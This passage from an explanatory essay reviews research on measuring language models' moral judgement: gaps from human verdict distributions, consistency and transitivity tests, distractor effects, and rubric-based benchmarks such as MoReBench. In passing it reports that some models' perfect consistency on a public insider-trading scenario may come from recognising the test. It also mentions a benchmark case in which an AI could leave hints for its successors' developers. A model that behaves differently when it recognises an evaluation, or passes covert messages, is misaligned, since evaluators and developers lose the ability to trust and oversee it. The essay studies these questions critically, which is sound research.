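Another approach compares a model with the whole range of human verdicts instead of looking for one correct verdict. For this purpose, Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, built the Moral Dilemma Dataset, which contains 1,618 real dilemmas and 51,776 human judgements from the Reddit forum that Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used. In one case, a parent of two asks whether it is all right not to pay for a brother's graduate school.

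Models tended to side with the narrator in the original posts, which might also have been in their training data. Russo and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini retell each dilemma in neutral terms and kept only the 7.2% that it never flagged as resembling posts from the forum.

They then asked each model about a dilemma as many times as there were human judgements, and compared the share of its answers that found the behaviour acceptable with the share of human judgements that did. If 60% of people accept the behaviour and a model accepts it in 90% of its answers, the gap is 0.30. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025. The average gap was about 0.25 for OpenAI's models and about 0.28 for Anthropic's. A mixed panel of models had the smallest gap, at 0.22.

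The models matched people well when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, the gap between the models and people rose to about 0.30 for the panel and 0.34 for OpenAI's models, and the models often kept giving the same verdict.

The measure itself produces part of this rise. A judge that always gives the majority's verdict has a gap of at most 0.1 when 90% or more of people agree, but between 0.4 and 0.5 when the majority is 60% or less. The dataset has about the same number of dilemmas at each level of agreement, so this judge would average roughly 0.25, about the same as OpenAI's models. A thoughtful judge with a settled view on every case would also do badly on cases where people are divided.

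Randomness, on the other hand, improves the score. Russo and colleagues ran each model at two settings of *temperature*, which controls how much its answers vary. Every model had a smaller gap at the higher setting. GPT-4o-mini's fell from 0.34 to 0.25, though its grasp of the dilemmas had not changed. On an evenly split case, a model could match people perfectly by tossing a coin. It would then contradict itself half the time and get the worst possible error rate on the repeated-question test described earlier.

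The gap is therefore a useful measure of how well a model represents the forum, but not of how well it judges. Russo and colleagues also found some evidence about where the gap comes from by sorting the values that people and models cited in their explanations into 60 types. The ten most common values made up 81.6% of mentions for models and 35.2% for people, with each group's top ten counted separately. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

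The researchers then gave the models a different set of values to apply each time, drawn from those people usually cite on the dilemma's topic. The average gap fell from 0.22 to 0.08, and on 300 new dilemmas it fell from 0.24 to 0.11. Value sets based on six broad moral foundations, drawn in the same way, brought no improvement, so extra variety in the answers probably doesn't explain the whole effect. A good part of the gap seems to come from the values the models weigh by default, not from an inability to follow the cases.

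## Does consistency show competence whatever the verdict?

An observer can check whether a judge contradicts itself without an answer key or other judges for comparison. If the judge condemns a bear hunt but approves of the same hunt described in other words, a vegetarian and a hunter can both see that something has gone wrong. Several research groups have based tests of moral competence on this idea. These tests can expose errors without relying on the observer's own moral verdicts, but a judge can pass them and still have appalling values.

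### Four conditions for a coherent policy

Libert and colleagues, whose chemical-leak scenario appeared in the first section, try to measure competence from behaviour alone. They look at a judge's *policy*, meaning the verdict it reaches in each situation. They call a policy coherent if the verdict stays the same while the morally relevant features do, and changes when those features change decisively.

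In their experiments, an AI agent either takes a certain action or doesn't. The researchers reword the situation in five ways, raise the stakes in five steps, and record the share of trials, p, in which the agent takes it. They then score four conditions. The formulas for the first two omit corrections for sampling noise.

*Stability* means that rewording makes no difference. The researchers calculate how much p varies between the five wordings and divide by 0.30, the largest variance that five shares can have:

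S = 1 − √(average variance between wordings / 0.30)

An agent has a stability of about 0.60 if, regardless of the stakes, it acts in 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of trials under the five wordings.

*Monotonicity* means that as the stakes rise, p stays level or moves in one direction, without going back and forth:

M = net change from lowest to highest stakes / total movement along the way

If p goes from 10% to 30%, then 20%, 60% and 90%, the net change is 80 points and the total movement is 100 points, so M is 0.80 (about 0.86 with the noise correction).

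*Decisiveness* means that at each level of stakes the agent acts nearly always or nearly never:

D = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

A coin flip scores 0, and an agent that always acts in 90% of trials scores 0.64.

*Pareto viability* concerns cases where everybody with a stake prefers the same option and every authority permits it. If the agent chooses that option in a share c of these cases, then

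P = 2c − 1

The overall score C is the fourth root of S × M × D × P, with a negative P counting as zero. An agent that scores zero on any one condition therefore scores zero overall.

### Nine models in three dilemmas

In each scenario, the agent's instructions conflict with somebody's wishes or interests. In the chemical leak scenario, an engineer asks the agent to intervene, but the agent needs a manager's approval. The threatened damage grows from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school.

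In the sales scenario, the agent's instructions favour selling an upgrade to customers whose plan doesn't suit them. A confused elderly customer has already refused an upgrade because of the cost, and the price rises to half the customer's monthly pension. In the banking scenario, someone asks how the company handles personal data. The agent can answer or send a link to the privacy policy, and its instructions favour the link.

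All three scenarios also have resolved versions, in which extra information makes everyone agree on one option. Each model went through 2,500 trials of the ambiguous versions and 1,000 of the resolved ones per scenario, or 10,500 trials in all.

| | Chemical leak | Banking | Sales | Average score | Largest shift from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 88 points |
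| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 55 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 99 points |
| Llama 3.3 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 73 points |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 46 points |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 86 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.21 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 77 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.89 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 75 points |
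| GPT-5.4 | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 97 points |

No model did well in all three scenarios. Indecision was a common weakness, and in the banking scenario six of the nine models had a decisiveness below 0.20. Monotonicity was rarely a problem, with only five of the 27 scores below 0.9.

The banking scenario also shows how this method differs from an agreement rate, because two models made opposite choices and got nearly the same score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the question directly almost every time, while Kimi K2.6 followed its instructions and held back in 85% to 90% of trials. Claude lost points because it kept disclosing details even after the legal team said that the internal documents contained errors and the customer asked to read the policy online.

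The shifts in the last column are each model's worst case at a single level of stakes, so they overstate the usual effect of rewording. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) found much more stability. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave the same verdict on at least nine of ten pairs of reworded scenarios. Ten pairs is a small sample, but the difference may also come from the task, since a model that only has to say whether an act is wrong might be steadier than an agent that has to choose between conflicting demands.

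The format of the question can also affect the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva changed where the instructions appeared and whether the explanation came before the verdict, models gave the same verdict only about two thirds of the time.

Libert and colleagues offer two explanations for the instability they found, and their data fit both. The model may have a policy but apply it with errors, or it may react to particular wordings without any underlying policy. In the second case, a possibility raised in the first section, the model has no standard of its own to misapply.

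### Perfect scores for bad judges

An agent that declines to act in every trial always has p = 0, so it is perfectly stable and decisive. It is also perfectly monotonic, because the formula doesn't count a flat line as a reversal. But when everybody agrees on an option, declining is right only in the half of cases where they want the agent to hold back. This gives c = 0.5, P = 0 and C = 0, so only the test's last condition rules this agent out.

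Suppose the agent now makes one exception and acts if everyone with a stake wants it to and every authority permits it. P and C both rise to 1. This agent outscores all nine models, although it would let the chemicals reach the school while it waited for a manager to approve.

The opposite agent, which acts unless everyone agrees that it shouldn't, also scores 1. It would recommend the upgrade to the confused customer every time, even if it cost half a month's pension. Llama 3.3 came close to this policy in the chemical leak, where its score rounds to 1.00. Several of the smaller models did what the engineer asked however high the stakes were, but changed their decision when the added information settled the matter.

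The fourth root also turns a low P into a much higher C. Suppose the declining agent makes its exception only one time in ten and ignores what everybody wants the other nine times. Then c is 0.55, P is 0.10 and C is 0.56, which is still higher than GPT-5.4's average.

Consistency can also come from recognising the test. In a separate experiment on insider trading, Libert and colleagues changed details such as the company's name and the wording of messages. Llama 3.3 broke the law in 0% to 88.7% of trials, depending on the version. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B never did, in 27,000 trials altogether. Their perfect consistency could come from a firm objection to insider trading, or from training that taught them to refuse this particular scenario, which had been public for some time.

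*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) provides more direct evidence that a model can become more consistent without judging any better. The researchers trained a small Gemma 4 model on dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated highest. Swapping the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3% of ambiguous cases before training and 6.6% afterwards.

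But the trained model got worse at matching fables to their morals (from 56.5% to 53.4%). In 44% of personal disputes, about as many as before, it sided with whichever party told the story. Siding with both parties to a dispute is also inconsistent, so the training reduced one inconsistency but not the other. Adding four worked examples to the prompt, without any training, reduced the order effect more than training did, to 2.1%.

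### Rankings that go in circles

A judge's verdicts can each look sensible but be inconsistent with each other. Suppose it says that whipping a pony is worse than cheating at cards, that cheating at cards is worse than laughing at a friend, and that laughing at a friend is worse than whipping a pony. No ranking of these acts from bad to worse can produce all three verdicts. Verdicts that never form such a cycle are *transitive*.

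Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, looked for cycles in five models' choices. They used six sets, ranging from serious wrongs to mild ones. Each set contained seven one-sentence wrongs, each violating a different principle, such as fairness, loyalty or care for others' physical well-being. The models had to choose the worse act in each of the 21 possible pairs in a set. The researchers presented every pair in both orders, which gave 60 groups of 21 choices.

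The researchers read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output instead of estimating it by asking repeatedly. This meant turning off the models' reasoning modes, so the results may not hold for models that reason before answering.

In 36 of the 60 groups, a single ranking matched the more probable answer in every pair. Only 8 groups passed a stricter test, which required that answer to have a probability of at least 90% in every pair. GPT-5.2 did best on the easier test, passing in 10 of its 12 groups, and Llama 4 did worst, passing in 4.

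The models were more consistent than these pass rates suggest. Each group contains 35 possible trios of acts, and the paper's list of violations contains 39 cycles across 2,100 trios, or just under 2%. A judge answering at random would produce cycles in a quarter of all trios and would complete a whole group without one about once in 400 attempts. Most of the groups that failed had only one cycle.

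The order of the options was a bigger problem. Swapping the order changed the ranking or the cycles in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one of the milder sets, Llama 4's rankings of seven acts were perfectly transitive under both orders. In the first ranking, a man whipping his pony was second worst, and a coach celebrating with the team that had just beaten his own was least bad. When the options in every pair were swapped, the coach's celebration ranked worst and the whipping second least bad.

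A judge that always picks the first option could still give transitive answers. If a tester works down a fixed list and always shows the earlier act first, the judge's answers will form a consistent ranking that copies the list. Reversing the order within every pair will reverse the ranking. Transitivity therefore doesn't show that a judge has compared anything, which is why Wasson and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient for this kind of competence.

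Wasson and colleagues also averaged each model's 12 groups. Four of the five models then had a transitive ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. They regard this shared hierarchy as an artefact of averaging. They say the averaged rankings match none of the individual ones, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking is identical to its ranking of the fourth set.

Their warning is reasonable, but averaging over both orders also helps cancel a bias towards the first option, much as repeated questioning cancels random errors. The hierarchy could be a real tendency that the bias had hidden, or it could reflect the examples, since in every set people had rated the physical harms as more serious than the disloyal acts.

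### Principles and verdicts

An older test looked for contradictions between what models say about values in general and how they judge particular acts. In *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024) used one questionnaire to ask GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 how much values such as fairness and loyalty matter, and another to have them rate 68 specific wrongs. Overall, the models were about as consistent as people within each questionnaire. But the researchers called the models hypocritical because their answers about values explained at most about 10% of the variation in their ratings of the wrongs, compared with 17% to 38% for people.

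The comparison with people is misleading. The human figures come from many individuals with different values, so those who care more about loyalty can also judge disloyalty more harshly. The model figures come from asking one model repeatedly. A model with settled values would answer the same way every time, which leaves no variation to explain. Claude came close to this when the questionnaire about values came first, answering each of the 30 items the same way in every run. Nunes and colleagues could therefore have found hypocrisy in a model that applied its principles faithfully.

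### Smells, picnics and other distractions

Some psychological experiments suggest that people are more helpful when they can smell cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in language models. They collected 30 short stories and 30 pictures, some pleasant, some neutral and some unpleasant, and placed them before moral questions. For example, a model might read about a foul smell and then choose whether to help or ignore a hit-and-run victim.

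In clear-cut cases like this one, the unpleasant stories lowered Llama 3.2 3B's probability of following the moral rule by more than 30 percentage points on average. But pleasant and neutral stories lowered it too. Across all the models, the largest drop compared with neutral stories was a little over 10 points. Much of the effect therefore came from adding any story at all. Three of the four models had only 3 or 4 billion parameters, and the fourth, GPT-4.1, showed no significant effect in several comparisons.

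Telling models to ignore irrelevant details didn't reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to those details. Letting them reason first reduced the effect but didn't remove it. In one case, Qwen3-4B read about an untidy roommate and reasoned that the user might be in a bad mood, which could affect the user's decision. It was predicting what someone would do when the question was what they should do. This reasoning is better evidence of incompetence than the changed probability, because it shows that the model relied on the wrong consideration.

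### When wavering is reasonable

Even if consistency doesn't prove competence, inconsistency might disprove it, depending on the kind of inconsistency. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one donated kidney. A hospital might draw lots, and many people would consider this the fairest solution. An AI system that chose each patient half the time would score 0 for decisiveness, and therefore 0 overall.

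Libert and colleagues can reply that a torn judge can defer to a human, since they count consistent waiting as decisive. This works if waiting does little harm. But in the chemical leak, waiting is one of the two contested options, and a judge that finds them evenly balanced has no moral reason to choose the same one every time. Their complaint about unpredictability is still fair. A factory owner may want to know in advance what the agent will do, and that is a reason to prefer a predictable agent, but it isn't evidence that the agent judges better.

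Changing a decision as the stakes rise can be reasonable too. An agent might ignore a tiny leak, stop a moderate one, and leave a potential catastrophe to humans because a wrong decision would do so much harm. If it waits at the two lowest levels, acts at the next two, and waits at the highest, its first and last choices are the same, so M and C are both 0.

Even a slight variation in how often an agent declines can also produce a score of 0. For example, an agent scores 0 if it declines every time at the lowest and highest stakes but 98% of the time in between.

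A cycle can arise from indecision between sensible rankings. A judge might be torn between three rankings of the pony (A), the card game (B) and the unkind laugh (C), each ordered from worst to least bad: ABC, BCA and CAB. If it uses each ranking a third of the time, it will say that A is worse than B in two thirds of trials, B worse than C in two thirds, and C worse than A in two thirds. Its usual answers then form a cycle, although the ranking it uses on each occasion is consistent.

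*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that such mixtures may explain some of the apparent inconsistency in language models. Wasson and colleagues also tested for them and found that no mixture of rankings could account for any of the 24 groups that contained cycles. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) also found models inconsistent across similar scenarios when the researchers held them to one ethical stance, which should have limited any switching between standards. So this charitable explanation is possible but doesn't cover all the evidence.

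A 99-point shift caused by rewording is much harder to explain charitably. A judge that rates two options about equally should still do so when the same facts are reworded.

### Who decides what is irrelevant?

All these tests require somebody to decide which details matter morally, a problem raised in the first section. Shaw and colleagues removed stories about a death in the family, because bereavement might excuse someone from their usual duties, but kept stories about milder misfortunes. A more forgiving observer might think that a miserable day also excuses a little selfishness, and would then count some of the changed answers as sensitivity to circumstances. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that moral irrelevance is subjective and depends on context.

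Libert and colleagues face the same problem when they raise the stakes. They say monotonicity applies only when one quantity increases and everything else of moral importance stays fixed. But a larger spill may also change who should decide, as it does for the agent that leaves catastrophes to humans. Treating the five spills as steps on one scale assumes that this change doesn't matter.

Deciding when everyone agrees also requires a moral view. In one version of the sales scenario, the elderly customer's supervisory contact asks for the upgrade, and the researchers count recommending it as the right choice. Someone who highly values personal independence might object that the customer had already said no. An agent that kept respecting that refusal would lose points for a difference in values. In the chemical leak scenario, the vegetarian might ask whether "everyone" includes the animals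 in the wildlife reserve.

Libert and colleagues describe Pareto viability as their framework's only normative commitment, and they admit that people could contest their choices about whose agreement and authority count. They don't claim that a high score makes a judge good. They call the four conditions a floor, not a target, because an AI system can't reliably act on whatever values people want it to have if its decisions depend on how someone phrases the situation. They also advise against using the score as a training reward, because this might produce rigid rule-followers with a few built-in exceptions, like the agent that declines until everybody agrees.

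This reply answers the objection about monstrous judges, since a floor doesn't have to exclude them. It works less well for decisiveness and monotonicity, because a floor should hold for every reasonable standard, and some reasonable standards allow lotteries or leave the gravest decisions to humans. Stability under rewording is the strongest candidate for the floor. A hospital could reject a system that allocates kidneys differently when the same patient's notes say "physician" instead of "doctor", even before anyone had decided which patients should come first. But if one stable system favoured the youngest patients and another the richest, the test would give the hospital no reason to prefer either.

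## Can the reasons be graded without grading the verdict?

Observers can grade a model's reasons without grading its verdict, and people who would decide a case differently often agree on much of what a good analysis should mention. But someone still has to choose which points to look for and how much each one counts, and those choices depend partly on that person's values. Researchers can make the points general enough for almost everyone to accept, but then almost every model gets a high score.

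Suppose the hospital asks its two stable systems to explain how they allocate kidneys. The one that favours the richest patients might never mention who is likely to die without a transplant. Observers who disagree about which patient should come first could still fault it for that omission.

### Five tasks instead of one verdict

Kilov and colleagues compare predicting people's moral verdicts to predicting their answers to arithmetic questions, where a perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes too.

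They therefore split moral judgement into five tasks. A judge considering the bear hunt would have to list the features that matter morally (such as the bear's pain), divide 100 points among them by importance, explain why each one matters, reach a conclusion, and say what else it would need to know (such as whether the bear has cubs).

Their first experiment used 12 published cases, including Kohlberg's Heinz dilemma. Twenty-two members of the public and six models from 2024 and early 2025 answered the questions. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case, judging partly by how persuasive they found it. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs and said which did better at each task.

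The second experiment used 12 new cases that hid the important facts among irrelevant ones. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. The story mentions the warm weather, a passing train and, in the same flat tone, three thin children in worn-out clothes. The judge must then say what else Ethan should do. A judge that considers only the cat misses signs that the children may need help.

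This time the researchers also collected answers from professional philosophers, and 586 people did the rating. The table lists every model that differed significantly from the members of the public.

| Task | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Finding relevant features | GPT-4o +0.33, o1 +0.24, DeepSeek V3 +0.17, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.14 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.35, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.21, DeepSeek V3 −0.14 |
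| Weighting them | GPT-4o +0.28, o1 +0.25, Claude 3.7 Sonnet +0.18 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet −0.34, Gemini 1.5 Flash −0.17 |
| Giving reasons | GPT-4o +0.18 | None |
| Reaching a conclusion | Llama 3.3 +0.20 | None |
| Noticing missing information | DeepSeek V3 +0.22, Llama 3.3 +0.20, GPT-4o +0.17, Gemini 1.5 Flash +0.16 | Gemini 1.5 Flash did better |

These scores come from the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates how often one competitor will beat another, and the human answers have a score of 0. The reversal is moderate, since GPT-4o's answer, at +0.33, would beat the human answer about 58% of the time, and Claude's, at −0.35, would beat it about 41% of the time.

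Kilov and colleagues think the models did worse on the new cases because published cases make it easier to see what matters. Their writers usually leave out irrelevant details, use words like "steal" that signal what is at stake, and end with a clear choice. Readers can also assume that anything a short story mentions is there for a reason, but that assumption is misleading in the new cases.

But the two sets of cases differed in more than clutter. The models' training data probably included Heinz but can't have included the new cases. The two sets also had different human writers and raters. Because scores are relative to the human answers, a model's score could fall just because the second group wrote better ones. The experiment shows that these models scored lower on unfamiliar, cluttered stories, but not how much of the drop came from the clutter.

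### Which features are relevant?

Another of the new cases shows why an observer's values still matter. Julian has just read a book about how intelligent octopuses are. At her eightieth birthday dinner, his grandmother proudly serves him grilled octopus while the whole family watches.

A vegetarian could easily think that the octopus's capacity to suffer is the most important feature of the case, while a hunter might think that Julian should mostly worry about his grandmother's feelings. Kilov and colleagues' raters didn't have to mention the verdict when they compared features, but their own values could still have influenced the comparison.

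The raters agreed only moderately. For a typical pair of answers, 72% of raters chose the same one in the first experiment and 73% in the second. But if ten people chose between two answers at random, the more popular answer would get 62% of the choices on average, so chance alone would produce much of that agreement.

The philosophers did no better than other people at any of the tasks. The raters were members of the public, so this could mean that philosophical training doesn't help much with everyday cases, or that the raters didn't value what it adds.

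### The same case with and without noise

One way to isolate the effect of noise is to give a model the same case with and without the irrelevant details. Kilov, Lazar and three co-authors did this in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (July 2026). They had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 cases about concerns such as care, fairness and loyalty, in settings from the home to public institutions. They added the distracting stories from Shaw and colleagues to some versions, and irrelevant details or an unrelated chat history to others.

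Eight recent models listed the morally relevant features of each version. A program then converted every feature into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It used these numbers to match each feature in one answer with the most similar feature in the other, then averaged the similarity scores. An average of 1 would mean that every feature had a perfect match.

Under noise, the models' average similarity scores were between 0.80 and 0.86, far higher than the averages for answers to unrelated cases, which were between 0.57 and 0.69 depending on the model. A model with only half a billion parameters scored close to the level for unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, which suggests that the measure can detect failure.

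No person or automated grader has to rate the answers, which is a big advantage. But the average can hide a serious omission. Suppose a model lists six features of Ethan's visit, then leaves out the children when the story gets noisier. If the other five features match at 0.9 and the closest match for the children is 0.6, the score is 0.85, almost as good as the best model's. The measure gives every feature the same weight, so leaving out the children lowers the score no more than leaving out the cat's bed.

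Like other tests of consistency, this one can't show that a model's original list was any good, so the researchers relied on earlier comparisons with people to judge that. They also needed two human experts to confirm, on a sample of 30 cases, that the added details were irrelevant.

These results contradict the earlier experiment less directly than they may seem to, because the models are newer and the researchers compared each one with itself instead of with people. A model could find the same features with and without noise and still miss some that most people would notice.

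### A rubric for every case

Checking whether a model has found the right features requires a list of them. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, gives each of its 1,000 moral dilemmas a *rubric*, a list of points that a good analysis should contain or avoid. In about 59% of the dilemmas, an AI advises someone, and in the rest it has to act on its own.

Fifty-three people with advanced training in moral philosophy wrote the 23,018 criteria, about 23 per case. Some criteria cover the considerations an answer identifies. Others cover whether its reasoning is clear, whether it weighs the considerations against each other, and whether its advice is helpful and harmless. A separate set of 150 cases tests reasoning under named ethical theories.

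The experts gave each criterion a weight from 1 (slightly important) to 3 (critically important), or from −1 to −3 if it describes a fault. An answer satisfies a negative criterion by avoiding the fault. As the paper describes it, the score is

score = 100 × weight of satisfied criteria / total weight

with minus signs ignored. A perfect answer therefore gets 100, and one that makes every mistake and no good points gets 0.

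A rubric's weights can favour a verdict even if the rubric doesn't contain one. Suppose the vegetarian and the hunter agree on four criteria for an analysis of the bear hunt. One answer discusses the bear's suffering but not the local custom, and the other does the reverse.

| Criterion | Vegetarian's weight | Hunter's weight | Answer about suffering | Answer about custom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discusses the bear's suffering | 3 | 1 | Yes | No |
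| Discusses what the hunt means to local people | 1 | 3 | No | Yes |
| Considers the effect on the bear population | 2 | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Draws a conclusion that follows from its reasons | 3 | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Score from the vegetarian | | | 89 | 67 |
| Score from the hunter | | | 67 | 89 |

Both observers accept every criterion, and neither has graded the verdict. They still rank the answers in opposite orders because they disagree about how much an animal's suffering matters.

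### Do the rubrics favour one conclusion?

Chiu and colleagues tested for this kind of bias in 30 cases. One group of experts wrote strong arguments for a randomly chosen conclusion, and another group wrote strong arguments for the opposite one. The two sets received average scores of 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that the rubrics don't favour one line of reasoning over another.

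The test can't support that conclusion. Suppose every rubric is biased and gives 0.64 to arguments for its writer's preferred conclusion and 0.44 to arguments for the other. Because the first group received its conclusions at random, about half of its arguments would support the preferred conclusion, and so would about half of the second group's. Both groups would average about 0.54. To detect the bias, the researchers would have to measure the gap between scores within each case instead of comparing the two groups' averages.

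The experts' arguments were the best efforts of trained philosophers, at about 500 words each, and they still fell well short of full marks. It isn't clear how far short, because the paper's formula runs from −1 to 1, while its text describes a scale from 0 to 100. A score of 0.53 means that an argument satisfied about three quarters of the weight on the first scale, but only about half on the second. On either scale, good philosophers often left out things that other philosophers considered important.

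### Rewarding long answers

The researchers then scored 14 reasoning models, mostly on the *thinking traces* they produce before giving a final answer. The models satisfied 72% to 86% of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but only 27% to 65% of those for weighing considerations against each other.

In all five model families, the largest model scored lower than a smaller one. Chiu and colleagues suspect that smaller models spell out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to satisfy a criterion. When the researchers adjusted the scores for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families.

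So whether the larger models reason better depends on whether the observer prefers thorough or concise answers. A hospital ethics committee with a week to decide might want every consideration, but somebody who has to decide in five minutes might not.

### Asking models to write the rubric

Zhu and Lazar think that low scores on MoReBench are weak evidence that models reason badly. A good essay about a dilemma selects a few considerations and builds an argument from them, so leaving something out doesn't show that the writer is unaware of it. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked models to write a rubric for each case, as the philosophers had done. An automated grader, GPT-OSS-120B, then checked whether each human criterion made the same point as something in the model's rubric.

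| Model | Human criteria its rubric captured | Score of its ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 85.7% | 54.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.1% | 58.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4 |

These percentages account for the criteria's weights and cover 100 cases. The comparison supports Zhu and Lazar's main point, since every model could list many considerations that it left out of its ordinary answers. But the results for the small models are suspicious, because Llama 3.1 8B's rubrics captured more of the human criteria than those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is far more capable at most things.

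Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models know most of what matters morally in these cases. But the measure may barely distinguish good rubrics from mediocre ones. A longer list is more likely to contain a match, and GPT-5.4 wrote about 36 criteria per case compared with the philosophers' 23. Many criteria are also fairly generic. Almost any rubric will require an answer to consider the people affected and explain its conclusion.

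A simple control would compare the human criteria with a model's rubric for a different case. If the rubric for a dilemma about school exams captured 60% of the criteria for one about a rock band, a result of 86% would be much less impressive.

The result also depends heavily on how strictly the grader matches criteria. Zhu and Lazar also compared the criteria by numerical similarity, much as in the test of moral sensitivity. Over all 500 public cases, only 53.5% of the philosophers' points had a close match among the models'. As they point out, this method can miss the same idea in different words, so the figure is probably too low. But a grader that only has to decide whether two criteria make "the same underlying evaluative point" may well produce a figure that is too high.

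### What the models added

The models also included points that the philosophers had left out. Zhu and Lazar compared the philosophers' rubrics with those of 11 models on 100 cases where the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own. They counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosophers'.

The models' extra points differed in kind from the philosophers'. About 45% of the models' extra points were about practical wisdom or framing, such as suggesting concrete steps or presenting both sides fairly. Only 15% were about consequences, harms or benefits, compared with 36% of the philosophers'.

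One case concerns a music journalist who must decide whether to write about a much-loved band after allegations against its singer. Only the philosophers' rubric mentioned that another journalist might write the article anyway and that the rest of the band may have done nothing wrong. Only GPT-5.4's rubric mentioned that the investigation was still going on and that the journalist could consult an editor.

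All four points are sensible, but counting them can't settle which list is better. Someone who wants help thinking about the journalist's dilemma would probably learn more from the philosophers' two, while someone who wants to avoid a professional mistake might prefer GPT-5.4's. Zhu and Lazar also admit that people could dispute whether some of the models' practical advice counts as a moral consideration.

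### Specific criteria or general ones

Zhu and Lazar also think the scores were low because many of the philosophers' criteria were too narrow. Under MoReBench's instructions, a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include, not one particular line of argument. GPT-5.4 checked all 11,450 criteria for the public cases against this rule and rewrote those it flagged as violations. Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the changes. Together they changed 44% of the criteria.

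In one case, a therapist has recommended medication and the patient is reluctant to take it. One original criterion required the answer to describe how habitually ignoring the therapist's advice would set a bad precedent. An answer defending the patient's right to refuse would lose a point if it left out this opposing argument. The new version asks the answer to address both the importance of the therapist's recommendation and the patient's reasons for hesitating.

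The new criterion is fairer to both conclusions, and an observer who opposes the medication could accept it as easily as one who favours it. It is also much easier to satisfy, much as "Discuss the treaty" is an easier exam question than "Why did the treaty fail?"

The average score rose 18.4 points, from 70.9 to 89.3, and every model gained between 16.8 and 20.8 points. Almost all of the increase came from the rewritten criteria. In a separate check of five models, the share of these criteria that the models satisfied rose from 52–59% to 94–97%.

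Gemma 3 4B, a small model, now scored 89.0, less than a point below GPT-5.4. The gap between the best and worst models shrank from 11.7 points to 7.6. Because nearly every model passes, the test is of little use for identifying which ones reason best.

The higher scores could mean that the old criteria unfairly penalised good answers, or that the new ones let weak answers through. Chiu and colleagues asked experts to write answers of low, medium and high quality, which could help separate these explanations. The original rubrics gave the three levels significantly different scores. If the rewritten rubrics did too, it would be much easier to believe that the rewriting removed bias and did not just make the criteria easier to meet.

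The 44% figure also depends on which model does the checking. GPT-5.4 was the strictest of the three models Zhu and Lazar tried. On a sample of 100 cases, all three agreed that 23.8% of the philosophers' criteria broke the rule, compared with 5.8% of those written by models. So the philosophers' criteria do seem narrower, but it is hard to say by how much.

A narrow criterion can be a good one. Most people might not notice that an article about the band would also affect its innocent members, and noticing it may show real skill. A rule that keeps only what most good answers would include tends to remove such observations. It also requires knowing which answers are good before the rubric exists.

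### Whose list is it?

The 53 experts gave MoReBench far more philosophical knowledge than a crowd of annotators would have, but they weren't a neutral group. About 83% came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, and 74% were men. A second expert reviewed each rubric to reduce the influence of one person's views. But a reviewer is likely to leave most of a finished list unchanged, so the review doesn't show that two experts working separately would choose the same criteria.

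Chiu and colleagues did find that pairs of experts usually agreed on whether an answer met a given criterion (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But the vegetarian and the hunter could agree that an answer doesn't mention the bear's suffering and still disagree about whether it should.

Some criteria favor one side of a disputed question. In a case about an AI that could leave hints for the developers of its successors, the human-written rubric rewards answers that avoid implying that the AI has feelings or desires. Someone who considers it an open question whether the AI has them might see no reason to reward this caution. The rubric that the model Kimi K2.5 wrote for the same case instead covers the unequal power between the AI and its developers, which someone else might find irrelevant. Having models write rubrics instead of philosophers changes whose values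 the rubrics reflect, but doesn't make them value-free.

An automated grader can introduce values even when people wrote the whole rubric. Chiu and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B because it was nearly as accurate as the best grader they tested and cost about $2 instead of $156. On the hardest of five groups of answers, its F1 score, which penalises both missed and false matches with the human experts' decisions, was about 76%. As with Kasat and colleagues' graders, some of its mistakes could favour a writing style it shares with the models it grades.

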